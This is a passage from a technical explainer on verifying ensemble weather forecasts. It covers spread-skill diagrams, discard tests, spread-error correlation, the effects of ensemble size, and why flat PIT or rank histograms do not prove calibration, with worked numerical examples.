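The best possible SSREL is 0, and in the example SSREL is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.32 °C. Distances above and below the diagonal can't cancel, so the fault shows up in SSREL even though it didn't in the overall ratio. For the same reason, chance makes SSREL positive even for a perfect ensemble when the record is finite. With a spread near 3 °C and 50 independent cases per group, chance would produce an SSREL of about 0.24 °C. SSREL has the units of the forecast quantity, so values for temperature and wind aren't comparable.

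SSRAT is their version of the spread-skill ratio for the whole dataset. Because they average the standard deviations rather than the variances, the example has an SSRAT of 2.0/2.23, or about 0.9, instead of 1.00.

### The discard test

The discard test checks something simpler, whether the error falls when we remove the forecasts with the largest spread. We sort the cases by spread, remove, say, the top tenth, and calculate the error of the rest, then repeat with larger fractions.

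| Share discarded | Error of the remaining forecasts (°C) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.23 |
| 10% (spread of 4 °C) | 2.08 |
| 30% (spread of 3 °C or more) | 1.78 |
| 60% (spread of 2 °C or more) | 1.50 |

The monotonicity fraction, MF, is the share of steps at which the error does not rise, here 3 out of 3. The discard improvement, DI, is the average fall in error per step, here 0.24 °C.

The intermediate errors cancel when the falls are added up, so DI depends only on the first error, the last error and the number of steps. One large drop at the end can hide a series of rises, as happened with one of the networks Haynes and colleagues tested, so they recommend reporting MF and DI together. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same set of discard fractions.

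Based on this test, a forecaster who can tolerate an error of 1.8 °C could use the ensemble when its spread is below 3 °C and fall back on another method otherwise.

The discard test depends only on the order of the spreads. If we halved every spread, the ensemble would be badly underdispersive, but the test would discard the same days in the same order and give the same result.

### Why the spread-error correlation misleads

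An older approach skips the grouping and correlates each day's spread with that day's absolute error. This correlation is low even for perfect ensembles because, as the Glossary of Meteorology's *Spread skill correlation* entry explains, the spread estimates the expected size of the error rather than its size on a particular day.

Suppose a large, perfect ensemble has a spread of 1 °C on half the days and 3 °C on the other half. Each day's error is the spread multiplied by |z|, where z is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution. The average of |z| is √(2/π), or 0.80. The correlation follows in a few steps:

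- The spread has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.
- The absolute error averages 0.80 × 2 = 1.60.
- The mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so the variance of the absolute error is 5 − 1.60² = 2.45 and its standard deviation 1.57.
- The covariance of spread and absolute error is 0.80 times the variance of the spread, or 0.80.
- The correlation is 0.80/(1 × 1.57) = 0.51.

If the spreads are 1 and 1.2 °C instead, the same calculation gives 0.12. Both ensembles are perfect and would have every point on the diagonal, but the weather's predictability varies more when the spreads are 1 and 3 °C. If we pick one calm and one unsettled day at random, the calm day has the larger error 20% of the time with spreads of 1 and 3 °C, and 44% of the time with spreads of 1 and 1.2 °C.

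Hopson, Weiss and Webster, in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, express this with a "governing ratio" g, the square of the average spread divided by the average of the squared spread. For a large, perfect ensemble with normal errors, the correlation is

r = √(2/π) × √((1 − g) / (1 − 2g/π))

If the spread never changes, g is 1 and the correlation is 0. As the variation in spread grows without limit, g falls to 0 and the correlation rises to √(2/π), so it can never exceed about 0.80. This limit depends on which measures of spread and error we correlate. For the variance and the squared error, it is √(1/3), or 0.58, and the ensemble with spreads of 1 and 3 has a correlation of 0.40 instead of 0.51.

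Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, trace the 0.80 limit to a 1993 paper by Houtekamer. They measure the variability of spread by β, the standard deviation of its logarithm, and give typical values of 0.3 to 0.5 for real ensembles. If spread is log-normally distributed, as their model assumes, the correlation between spread and error in a perfect ensemble would be only 0.36 at β = 0.3 and 0.53 at β = 0.5. The studies they review, with perfect and imperfect models, generally found correlations no higher than 0.6 to 0.7.

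Regional differences in the correlation fit this account. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, studied forecasts by the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) and linked regional differences in the spread-skill relationship to how much the spread varied from day to day. They also argued that spread is most useful as a predictor when it is much larger or much smaller than usual. NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts* describes how scientists followed up two winters of these forecasts with a 21-year run of a simplified atmospheric model. The model's spread varied most over the eastern Pacific and eastern Atlantic, where slow shifts in the jet stream change how fast errors grow.

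A low correlation therefore doesn't show that the ensemble is bad, and a high one partly reflects the place and season. One remedy is to compare the correlation with what the same ensemble would achieve if it were perfect. Hopson and colleagues estimated this perfect correlation for ECMWF rain forecasts over the Brahmaputra basin by treating a randomly chosen member as the truth. At four lead times from one to ten days, the real correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.41 and the perfect ones from 0.49 to 0.68. The real correlation was about half the perfect one at one lead time and nearly three-quarters of it at the other three.

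A harder test compared the ensemble's spread with a simple statistical model that predicts the size of the error from the ensemble mean alone. Such a model is possible because errors in rain forecasts grow with the amount forecast. It did better than the spread on the normalized correlation. In a comparison of grouped cases, it was slightly better at short lead times and slightly worse at long ones. The spread was informative, but the simple model provided much of the same information.

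Correlating group averages instead of single days removes most of the scatter, so the correlation for a perfect ensemble approaches 1. But correlation doesn't measure slope. The four groups in the temperature example have a correlation of 0.99, even though the spread changes more than the error from group to group.

Van Schaeybroeck (2015), in *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread*, deals with the scatter by taking logarithms. The error is spread times |z|, so its logarithm is the logarithm of the spread plus the logarithm of |z|. This makes the scatter equally wide at every spread, which suits ordinary linear regression. A large, perfect ensemble has a slope of 1. In ECMWF forecasts over Europe, the relationship in the upper atmosphere was consistent with a perfectly reliable ensemble at intermediate lead times. Normal distributions built from only the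 ensemble's mean and spread scored better than the raw members.

### How small ensembles flatten the curve

Grouping cases averages out the scatter in the errors but not the scatter in the spreads. Suppose the truth and five ensemble members are drawn from the same normal distribution, whose variance is 1 every day. The ensemble is perfect apart from its size. The root-mean-square error of its mean is √(1 + 1/5) = 1.095 every day, because the weather's predictability never changes.

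But five members give only a rough estimate of the variance. On some days they happen to fall close together, and on others far apart. If we sort many such days by measured spread and divide them into fifths, we get:

| Fifth of the days | Lowest spread | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured spread | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 1.46 |
| Error | 1.095 | 1.095 | 1.095 | 1.095 | 1.095 |

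For a normal distribution, the variance of a sample is independent of the error in its mean, so the days with small measured spread have the same average error as the rest, and the diagram shows a horizontal line. The overall spread-skill ratio, corrected for ensemble size, is exactly 1, but a reader of the diagram would conclude that the ensemble is badly underdispersive on the left and overdispersive on the right.

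If the true variance changes from day to day, the curve slopes upwards, but less steeply than the diagonal. The bin with the highest measured spread mixes truly uncertain days with ordinary days on which the members happened to scatter widely, and these ordinary days pull the bin's error below its spread. In the bin with the lowest spread, ordinary days on which the members happened to bunch together pull the error above the spread.

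On squared axes, the slope of the best-fitting line for a perfect ensemble with normal members is

slope = A / (A + B)

A is the variance of the true variance v across all cases. B is the average sampling noise in the measured variance, which is 2/(M − 1) times the average of v². The table gives the slope for the two perfect ensembles whose correlations were 0.51 and 0.12.

| Members | True spreads 1 and 3 | True spreads 1 and 1.2 |
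|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

Simulations by Rupp and colleagues show the same pattern. With true standard deviations from 0.7 to 1.3, their perfect ensemble had a slope of 0.36 with ten members and 0.99 with 100. The formula gives 0.39 and 0.88. With 3,000 cases, chance would shift a simulated slope by about 0.06 either way.

A slope below 1 can therefore mean either that the model exaggerates changes in uncertainty or that the ensemble is too small to measure them accurately. Adding members reduces the noise in the measured spread, but the number needed depends on how much the spread varies with the weather. Fifty members are plenty if it varies threefold, but far too few if it varies by a fifth.

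Widening the groups makes each group's error less noisy but doesn't reduce the flattening, because the days are still sorted by the noisy spread. In the five-member example, merging the fifths gives fewer points on the same horizontal line. The flattening disappears only when all the days are in one group, and then the diagram just tests average spread against average error.

Smoothing the spread before sorting helps because it reduces the noise. If the true variance is constant over five days, and the members' deviations are independent from one day to the next, averaging five daily variances from a five-member ensemble estimates the variance as precisely as one day's variance from 21 members. Weather on neighbouring days is correlated, so the real gain is smaller. If the true uncertainty changes within the five days, smoothing also removes some of the signal.

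### Flat curves in subseasonal forecasts

Rupp and colleagues looked for this effect in ECMWF's winter forecasts from late 2015 to early 2025, two weeks to a month and a half ahead. At this range, forecasters hope for "windows of opportunity", periods when the weather is unusually predictable. Low spread would identify such a window only if it reliably meant low error.

They used the height of the 1000-hPa pressure surface, close to the ground, on a grid covering the Northern Hemisphere. At each grid point they sorted the cases into ten equal-sized groups by ensemble variance, plotted the average squared error of each group, and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call the Spread-Reliability Slope. By splitting larger ensembles into smaller ones, they obtained 2,840 forecasts with 10 members, 568 with 50 and 181 with 100.

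With ten members, the slope was close to zero almost everywhere. With 50, it reached 0.62 at a point in northern Europe but remained near zero in parts of eastern Canada, where even 100 members made no visible difference. A further test separated the effect of ensemble size from faults in the model by treating one member of each forecast as the truth, which makes the ensemble perfect by construction. The average slope over the hemisphere was 0.395 in this test and 0.391 against the real weather. On average, nearly all of the flattening comes from the limited number of members and the small variation in true uncertainty. The model's errors mostly made the slope higher in some regions and lower in others.

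Northern Europe and eastern Canada differ in how much the true uncertainty varies. Some forecasts for northern Europe had lower spread than others throughout, and this difference remained as the ensemble grew. One cause is the stratospheric polar vortex, the ring of strong winds high above the Arctic. After it breaks down, the Atlantic storm track shifts south and northern Europe becomes more predictable. The day-to-day fluctuations in spread within a single forecast shrank as the ensemble grew, just as sampling noise would, so Rupp and colleagues consider them entirely spurious. Nearly all the variation in spread over eastern Canada was of this kind.

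The slope for northern Europe fell from 0.63 to 0.41 when Rupp and colleagues removed the seasonal cycle from spread and error. A user who already knows that uncertainty changes between December and March therefore learns less from the spread than one would expect from the original slope.

Averaging the spread over days 14 to 46 removed most of the noise, so even ten-member ensembles could have steeper slopes than larger ensembles evaluated day by day.

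Rupp and colleagues also propose correcting the variance by pulling it towards its long-run average where the slope is low. Suppose the average variance is 2, today's is 4 and the slope is 0.5. The curve implies an expected squared error of 2 + 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 3, so the corrected variance should be 3. The paper's printed formula divides by the slope instead of multiplying by it, which would give 6 and magnify the noise. They evidently intend multiplication, because the accompanying text describes damping.

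### Calibrated spread that distinguishes no days

Suppose again that the true spread is 1 °C on half the days and 3 °C on the other half, but the forecaster can't tell them apart and gives a spread of 2.24 °C every day. The root-mean-square error is also 2.24 °C, so the diagram has one point, on the diagonal, and the SSREL is 0. The forecaster is calibrated, but the spread doesn't show which days' forecasts are more trustworthy. Errors of more than 3 °C occur on 0.3% of the days with a true spread of 1 °C and on 32% of the days with a true spread of 3 °C.

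A perfect ensemble, with the right spread for each day, would have an average CRPS 6.6% lower than a normal forecast with a constant spread of 2.24 °C. With true spreads of 1 and 1.2 °C, the gain would be only 0.2%. The weather thus limits how much a varying spread can add. Hopson (2014), in *Ensemble Forecasts with Useful Skill-Spread Relationships*, notes that the spread of real ensembles often varies too little to be useful in this way, whether or not they are calibrated.

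In *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014), Hopson recommends checking separately whether the spread is useful and whether it is reliable. The spread is useful if it varies enough to justify running an ensemble, which can be judged from the governing ratio g. If g is close to 1, a fixed spread taken from past errors would do almost as well. Reliability is tested by checking whether the error follows the spread, with a perfect ensemble as the benchmark. Hopson applies both checks to temperature forecasts for the western United States and to forecasts of the Brahmaputra's flow. Statistical correction could make the spread as reliable as a perfect ensemble's, but it could also reduce the variation that made the spread informative.

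The check on usefulness is harder with small ensembles because their spread also varies by chance. In the five-member example the true spread is constant, yet g is 0.88 instead of 1, and β is 0.40, in the middle of the range that Grimit and Mass consider typical. Variation in spread is evidence of usefulness only if it exceeds what sampling noise would produce.

Grimit and Mass measured the possible benefit with 10,000 simulated forecasts by a perfect 50-member ensemble with β = 0.5. They predicted the distribution of each day's error and compared its CRPS with that of a baseline that always used the full record of past errors. Taking the distribution directly from the ensemble improved the score by 6.0%, and using past errors from days with similar spread improved it by 3.1%. Most of the gain came from days with very high or very low spread, in line with Whitaker and Loughe's argument.

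The benefit also depends on what the user needs to know. Grimit and Mass divided the climatological range into ten equally likely categories and predicted whether the outcome would fall in the category the ensemble favoured. Grouping past cases by variance gave a Brier skill score of 0.025. Grouping them by the share of members in the fullest category gave 0.103, and using the ensemble directly gave 0.164. For a yes-or-no decision, the standard deviation can be a poor summary of the disagreement among members.

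### Does the diagonal say anything about ranking?

If several groups with different spreads all lie on the diagonal, the groups with larger spread must have larger errors, so the model has ranked the groups correctly. Discarding the group with the largest spread then removes the largest average error, and the error of the remaining cases has to fall. Haynes and colleagues therefore overstate the difference between the two tests when they say that the discard test concerns only ranking and the spread-skill diagram only calibration, and that the curve could follow the diagonal even if the model ranked its uncertainties badly.

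Their claim does hold for the forecaster with a constant spread, because there is no ranking to test. It also holds inside the groups. Suppose an ensemble has spreads of 1, 2, 3 and 4 °C equally often, with errors of 2, 1, 4 and 3 °C respectively. If we group the two smaller spreads together and the two larger together, both points lie exactly on the diagonal, at 1.58 and 3.54 °C. If we give each spread its own group, all four points lie off the diagonal.

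The result of the discard test also depends on the fractions discarded. Discarding half of these forecasts lowers the error from 2.74 to 1.58 °C, but discarding three-quarters brings it back up to 2 °C, because the forecasts with the smallest spread are not the most accurate.

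## Why a flat PIT histogram does not prove calibration

The spread-skill diagram compares the size of the errors with the spread, while the PIT and rank histograms show where in the forecast distribution the outcomes fall. Calibrated forecasts make both histograms flat, apart from chance variation. But faults on different days can cancel out, so a flat histogram doesn't prove calibration, although verifiers often treat it as proof.

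### Building the histograms

PIT stands for probability integral transform. It is the forecast's cumulative probability at the value that occurred:

PIT = F(y)

Suppose the forecast for the town is a normal distribution with a mean of 18 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C, and the temperature reaches 22 °C. That is 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the PIT is 0.91. An outcome at the forecast's median has a PIT of 0.5, and one far below the forecast has a PIT near 0. Verifiers sort the PIT values for all cases into bins of equal width from 0 to 1 and plot the share of cases in each. Gneiting and colleagues consider 10 or 20 bins adequate.

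The rank histogram is the ensemble version of the PIT histogram. Verifiers count how many members lie below the observation. Nine of the town's ten members are below the observed 22 °C, so the observation has rank 10 out of 11. Three groups proposed this histogram independently in 1996 and 1997, and meteorologists also call it the Talagrand diagram, after a member of one group.

A rank histogram needs a rule for observations that tie with ensemble members, especially for rain. The Python package scores divides each tied case equally among the possible ranks, according to its *Rank Histogram* tutorial. If six of ten members forecast no rain and the day stays dry, the observation could have any rank from 1 to 7, so each of these ranks receives a seventh of a case.

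Calculating the PIT from the ensemble's step function can make a perfect ensemble look miscalibrated. With ten members, the step function can only give 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and for a perfect ensemble these 11 values are equally likely. In a histogram with ten equal bins, two of the values fall in the same bin, which then holds 18% of the cases. The rank histogram avoids this problem because it has one bar for each rank.

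A large ensemble has many ranks, and with a short record the bars become ragged. Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, spreads the ranks over any number of bins by converting each rank r to

(r − 1 + U) / (M + 1)

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. The 51 ranks of a 50-member ensemble then fit into, say, ten bins, and a perfect ensemble still gives a flat histogram. To find out how people judge flatness, Heinrich asked more than 15 statisticians to label 432 histograms. From their answers Heinrich estimates that, with 100 independent cases and more than nine bins, a reader will wrongly reject a perfectly calibrated forecaster over a third of the time. With 60 cases, that happens with more than six bins. Formal tests don't need the coarser bins and should use the ranks directly.

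### Why calibration makes them flat, and what other shapes mean

If the forecast distribution is right, the outcome has a 10% chance of falling in each tenth of that distribution. This holds for wide and narrow forecasts alike, so it also holds when verifiers pool all the days. Similarly, if the truth is exchangeable with the members of an M-member ensemble, meaning it behaves like one more member, it is equally likely to have any of the M + 1 ranks.

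The scores tutorial simulates several faults with 100,000 cases and ten members. Each day has its own true mean μ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome varies around μ with variance 1. A flat histogram would have 9.1% of the cases at every rank.

| Forecaster | Lowest rank | Highest rank | Shape | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 9.1% | 9.2% | Flat | 0.5650 |
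| Mean 0.3 too high | 14.1% | 5.5% | Slopes down to the right | 0.5885 |
| Mean 0.3 too low | 5.5% | 14.3% | Slopes up to the right | 0.5902 |
| Spread 1.3 times too large | 5.3% | 5.3% | Dome | 0.5755 |
| Spread 1.3 times too small | 14.0% | 14.0% | U | 0.5725 |
| Same climatological forecast every day | 9.1% | 9.1% | Flat | 0.8005 |

When forecasts are too high, outcomes tend to fall among the lowest members, which raises the left side of the histogram. When the spread is too small, outcomes often fall outside the ensemble and raise both ends, and when the spread is too large, they collect in the middle. These are the usual interpretations of the histogram's shape, but each can be wrong.

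The climatological forecaster in the last row has a flat histogram but scores much worse than all four forecasters with faulty histograms, so a flat histogram does not guarantee a good forecast. The climatological forecasts are still calibrated, only uninformative. A harder case is a forecaster who is miscalibrated every day but has a flat histogram anyway.

### Four forecasters with flat histograms

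Thomas Hamill described such a forecaster in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001). Gneiting and colleagues included it in their simulation, along with an informed ("ideal") forecaster, a climatological one and a fourth called unfocused. The simulation uses the same weather as the scores tutorial.

| Forecaster | Forecast on a day with true mean μ |
|---|---|
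| Ideal | Normal, mean μ, variance 1 |
| Climatological | Normal, mean 0, variance 2, every day |
| Unfocused | An equal mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1, one centred on μ and the other on μ + 1 or μ − 1, depending on a coin toss |
| Hamill's | One of three at random: mean μ + 0.5 and variance 1; mean μ − 0.5 and variance 1; mean μ and variance 1.69 |

The climatological forecaster passes because outcomes over all days do follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2.

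For the unfocused forecaster, the two kinds of day cancel exactly. Write Φ for the standard normal cumulative distribution, and measure everything from μ. On days when the extra component is 1 too high, the forecast's cumulative probability reaches p at some point x, where

½Φ(x) + ½Φ(x − 1) = p

On days when the extra component is 1 too high, the forecast reaches p at x, and the outcome lies below x with probability Φ(x). On days when it is 1 too low, the forecast is the same shape shifted down by 1, so it reaches p at x − 1, and the outcome lies below that point with probability Φ(x − 1). The two kinds of day are equally common, so the overall share of outcomes below the forecast's p point is the average of Φ(x) and Φ(x − 1), which is p. This holds for every p, so the histogram is flat even though the forecast is wrong every day.

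Hamill's forecaster relies on three faults that nearly cancel. The table shows how often the outcome falls in different parts of the forecast distribution.

| Forecast | Lowest tenth | Middle eight tenths | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 too high | 21.7% | 74.5% | 3.7% |
| 0.5 too low | 3.7% | 74.5% | 21.7% |
| Standard deviation 1.3 instead of 1 | 4.8% | 90.4% | 4.8% |
| All days | 10.1% | 79.8% | 10.1% |

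The biased forecasts put too many outcomes in the outer tenths, and the wide forecasts put too few there. In general, the share of outcomes below the forecast's p point is

⅓[Φ(z − 0.5) + Φ(1.3z) + Φ(z + 0.5)]

where z is the point with Φ(z) = p. Gneiting and colleagues show that this never differs from p by more than 0.0032. In a histogram with ten bins, the shortest bar would have 9.7% of the cases and the tallest 10.2%. With 10,000 independent cases, chance moves each bar by about 0.3 percentage points, so a verifier couldn't reliably tell this histogram from a flat one.

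Summarizing the PIT histogram in one number doesn't help either. Haynes and colleagues use the calibration deviation, PITD, which is the root-mean-square difference between the bars and their expected height. Hamill's forecaster has an underlying PITD of 0.0018, which is smaller than the measured PITD of about 0.003 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get by chance over 10,000 cases.

Checking the coverage of prediction intervals doesn't reveal the faults, because coverage is the area under part of the histogram. In the simulation, the 90% intervals contained 90.1% of outcomes for the unfocused forecaster and 89.5% for Hamill's. The intervals were wider than necessary, averaging 3.68 and 3.62 units compared with 3.29 for the ideal forecaster, but in practice a verifier has no ideal forecaster to compare with.

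### The same four on the other diagrams

The table shows the results each forecaster would get on the spread-skill diagram and the attributes diagram for continuous quantities, given very many cases. The CRPS values come from the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues.

| | Ideal | Climatological | Unfocused | Hamill's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest departure of the PIT from uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0032 |
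| Average spread | 1 | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Average error | 1 | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Points on the spread-skill diagram (spread, error) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 1.41) | (1.12, 1.12) | (1.0, 1.12) and (1.3, 1.0) |
| Mean outcome when the forecast mean is 2 | 2 | Not applicable | 1.62 | 1.72 |
| CRPS | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The unfocused forecaster's mean is halfway between its two components, always 0.5 from μ. Each component has variance 1 and is centered 0.5 from the forecast mean, so the forecast variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The outcome varies around μ with variance 1, so the mean squared error of the forecast mean is also 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The spread and the root-mean-square error are therefore both about 1.12. Because the spread never changes, the spread-skill diagram has a single point, which lies on the diagonal.

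Hamill's forecaster has an average variance of (1 + 1 + 1.69)/3 = 1.23 and a mean squared error of 1 + (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 1.17. The square roots are a spread of 1.11 and an error of 1.08, so the spread-skill ratio is 1.03, which most verifiers would accept. But grouping the days by spread shows that the error is smaller when the spread is larger. On days with a spread of 1.0, the forecast is always biased and the error is 1.12, while on days with a spread of 1.3, the mean is right and the error is 1.0. The spread-skill curve therefore slopes downwards.

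The attributes diagram shows the average outcome for each forecast mean. If the unfocused forecaster's mean is 2, μ is either 1.5 or 2.5. The forecaster treats these as equally likely, but μ follows a standard normal distribution, whose density is 7.4 times as high at 1.5 as at 2.5, so μ is 1.5 in 88% of these cases. The average outcome is therefore 0.88 × 1.5 + 0.12 × 2.5 = 1.62. For Hamill's forecaster, a forecast mean of 2 could come from a μ of 1.5, 2 or 2.5, with probabilities of 64%, 27% and 9%, and the average outcome is 1.72. Both curves are flatter than the diagonal. The climatological forecaster's mean is always 0, so its curve is a single point where the reference lines cross.

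The event version of the attributes diagram also shows that the unfocused forecaster is miscalibrated. When this forecaster gives a 91% probability that the outcome will exceed 0, the outcome exceeds 0 about 87% of the time.

The unfocused forecaster passes the PIT histogram and the spread-skill diagram but fails the attributes diagram. The error in its forecast mean adds to the squared error, and the second component of its forecast adds the same amount to the variance, so spread still matches error. Neither the PIT histogram nor the spread-skill diagram shows whether the forecast mean is too far from the climatological mean.

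The CRPS ranks the ideal forecaster best, the two miscalibrated forecasters next, and the climatological one worst. The exact climatological value is √(2/π) = 0.80, which agrees with the scores tutorial and is slightly above the simulated 0.78. You couldn't tell from its score alone that either miscalibrated forecaster was flawed, because both clearly beat climatology and only the comparison with the ideal forecaster shows that they could do better.

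### Do biases that average to zero escape the attributes diagram?

Haynes and colleagues also use Hamill's example to argue for using several diagrams. They write that the biases would average to zero, so the attributes diagram would not show them, but the spread-skill plot would show the excess spread. Their recommendation is sound, but their description of the diagrams is only partly right.

The biases average to zero over all days, but the attributes diagram groups days by forecast, and within those groups the biases don't cancel. Among days with a high forecast mean, forecasts that were too high are more common than forecasts that were too low. As Marzban, Wang and colleagues describe it in *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, Hamill's original version has the same true distribution every day, with a mean of 0. The forecast means are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the average outcome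 is 0 for all three, so the attributes diagram would show a horizontal line, which means the forecasts have no resolution.

Haynes and colleagues would be nearly right if the true mean varied with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. Values of μ half a unit apart would then be almost equally common. When Hamill's forecaster had a mean of 20, the average outcome would be 19.97, a gap too small to notice. The attributes diagram can therefore miss biases that are small compared with the natural variation if their sign is unrelated to the weather.

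The spread-skill diagram shows the excess spread, but only on the days with a standard deviation of 1.3. The biased forecasts look underdispersive because a bias adds to the error and not to the spread. Haynes and colleagues say in a footnote that all three distributions together generate excessive spread, because the biased ones put most values far above or below the truth. That would be true if verifiers pooled the members from all days into one distribution.

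### Probabilistic and marginal calibration

Gneiting and colleagues use these examples to distinguish two kinds of calibration. Forecasts have probabilistic calibration if, for every p between 0 and 1, the outcome falls below the forecast's p-quantile in a fraction p of cases. A PIT histogram tests this property. Forecasts have marginal calibration if the average of the forecast distributions equals the distribution of the outcomes.

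Probabilistic calibration and marginal calibration do not imply each other. The unfocused forecaster has the first but not the second. Gneiting and colleagues give an example of the reverse, a forecaster who gets the sign of μ wrong and issues forecasts with mean −μ and variance 1. Over many days these forecasts have exactly the right climate, because μ is as often positive as negative, but they are too cold on warm days and too warm on cold ones. The PIT histogram is strongly U-shaped, with 28% of outcomes in each outer tenth.

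To draw a marginal calibration plot, verifiers follow these steps:

1. For each value x, average the forecast probabilities that the outcome will be at or below x.
2. Find the share of outcomes that were at or below x.
3. Plot the difference between the two against x.

If the forecasts have marginal calibration, the curve stays close to zero. Outcomes are below −2 on 7.9% of days. The average forecast probability of this is also 7.9% for the ideal and climatological forecasters, but 10.3% for the unfocused forecaster and 9.8% for Hamill's. At +2 the differences have the same size and the opposite sign. The unfocused forecaster and Hamill's therefore both give extremes too much probability on average, which is visible in this plot but not in the PIT histogram. Neither check can reveal that a forecaster has no knowledge of the day's weather. The climatological forecaster passes both because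 it is calibrated in both senses.

Marzban and colleagues recommend a similar plot that compares quantiles (such as the median or the 90th percentile) instead of probabilities. It has one curve for each ensemble member, showing the difference between the member's quantiles and the observed ones. A constant offset indicates bias, a tilt indicates too much or too little climatological variance, and bends at the ends indicate that extremes are too common or too rare. The team applied this plot and rank histograms to 19 years of 48-hour temperature and wind forecasts from a ten-member ensemble at 90 US weather stations. The rank histograms mostly combined a U shape with a slope. In the quantile plots, the forecast climate was biased or badly scaled at some stations and had the wrong tails at others, and at still others the forecast and observed distributions looked entirely different. This check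 matters for ensembles in particular because members with too much climatological variance can also produce a flat rank histogram (*Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*).

### Separate histograms for different situations

The faults in Hamill's example occur on different days, so separating the days exposes them. The scores tutorial assigns the three faults to three places, with forecasts that are too low in a city, too high on a hill and too wide in a valley. The histogram pooled over all three places is almost flat. Giving the city ten times the weight of the other places makes the histogram slope upwards, as expected for forecasts that are too low. Giving the valley the extra weight instead makes it dome-shaped.

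Meteorologists call this stratification. The truth should look like another ensemble member given everything the forecaster knew, so the histogram should be flat within every group of days the forecaster could have identified in advance. Stratifying by the forecast mean also reveals the unfocused forecaster's miscalibration. When the mean is above 0, 57% of outcomes fall in the lower half of the forecast distribution, compared with 43% when it is below 0. Pooling the two groups gives exactly 50%.

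But Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz (2012), in *Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles*, found that stratifying a consistent ensemble can make it look inconsistent. For example, if a single member and the truth are drawn independently from the same distribution, the truth should be below the member half the time. On days when the member is above the median, it is at the 75th percentile on average, while the truth can still fall anywhere in the distribution, so the truth is below the member 75% of the time. The member seems to be biased high on those days, although nothing is wrong with it. Grouping a small ensemble's forecasts by measured spread also distorts the histograms, for the same reason that it flattens the spread-skill curve.

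Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue (2020), in *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence*, describe two ways to avoid this. Verifiers can group the days by information, other than the ensemble, that was known when the forecast started, such as the analysis, earlier observations or a separate high-resolution forecast. They can also group the days by a quantity that combines the members and the observation, such as the average of all of them. With this second method, swapping the truth with a member leaves the day in the same group, so a perfect ensemble keeps its flat histogram. In the single-member case, the truth is still below the member on half of the days when their sum is high.

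The forecast distributions of Hamill's forecaster and the unfocused forecaster contain no sampling noise, so their forecasts can safely be grouped by mean or spread. In a real ensemble, sampling noise distorts the histograms of forecasts grouped this way. The distortion is small with many members but may not be with ten. Grouping also leaves fewer cases for each histogram.

### U shapes from other causes

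Hamill also warned that a U shape, the usual sign of too little spread, can come from conditional bias. Suppose forecasts have the correct spread but are one standard deviation too high in winter and one too low in summer. The biases cancel over the year, so the histogram has no slope, but about 20% of the outcomes fall in each outer tenth of the PIT range. An unbiased ensemble with about two-thirds of the spread it needs would put about the same share in each. Widening the forecasts would flatten the histogram without removing either bias. Separate histograms for the two seasons would slope in opposite directions.

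Hamill's forecaster shows the same effect. On the days with a spread of 1.0, the spread equals the true standard deviation, but the two opposite biases put 12.7% of outcomes in each outer tenth, so the PIT histogram for those days is a shallow U.

Errors in the observations have a similar effect. In the earlier example, a thermometer error of 0.6 °C raised the measured error of a perfect ensemble from 0.8 °C, the same as its spread, to 1 °C. About 15% of the readings would fall in each outer tenth of that ensemble's forecast distribution. To correct for this, verifiers can add a random error of the thermometer's size to every member before ranking the observation. Members and readings then have the same scatter, and the histogram is flat again. Like the correction to the spread-skill ratio, this one works only if the assumed error size is right. Adding errors of 0.7 °C instead of 0.6 °C would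 put only 8.7% of the readings in each outer tenth.

Flat histograms for individual quantities also don't show that the ensemble gets the relationships between them right. Suppose the temperatures in two neighbouring towns have a correlation of 0.8, but the ensemble treats them as unrelated. Each town's histogram is flat. The histogram for the difference between the towns is a steep dome, with only 0.2% of outcomes in each outer tenth, because the real difference varies much less than the forecast one. The histogram for their sum is a U, with 17% in each outer tenth. Hamill makes this point about neighbouring points on a model grid. This matters to anyone who uses the forecasts together, such as a hydrologist adding up rain over a river basin.

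### Why dependent cases spoil tests of flatness

A histogram from a finite record is rarely exactly flat, so verifiers often test whether the departures are larger than chance would produce, usually with a chi-square test. The test statistic is the squared difference between the actual and expected number of cases in each rank, divided by the expected number and summed over all ranks. A large total indicates that the histogram isn't flat. The standard thresholds assume that the cases are independent, but the ranks from successive forecasts usually aren't.

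The dependence occurs even if the ensemble is perfect. A ten-day forecast for Monday and one for Tuesday both miss whatever develops in the nine days they share. If an unexpected warm spell sets in during that time, the observed temperature will probably have a high rank on both days. Similar ranks then occur in runs, so a reliable ensemble's histogram can have a few tall bars, or even a slope, after a hundred cases. Forecasts for nearby places on the same day are dependent in the same way. Hamill therefore recommends testing only cases far enough apart in time and space to count as independent.

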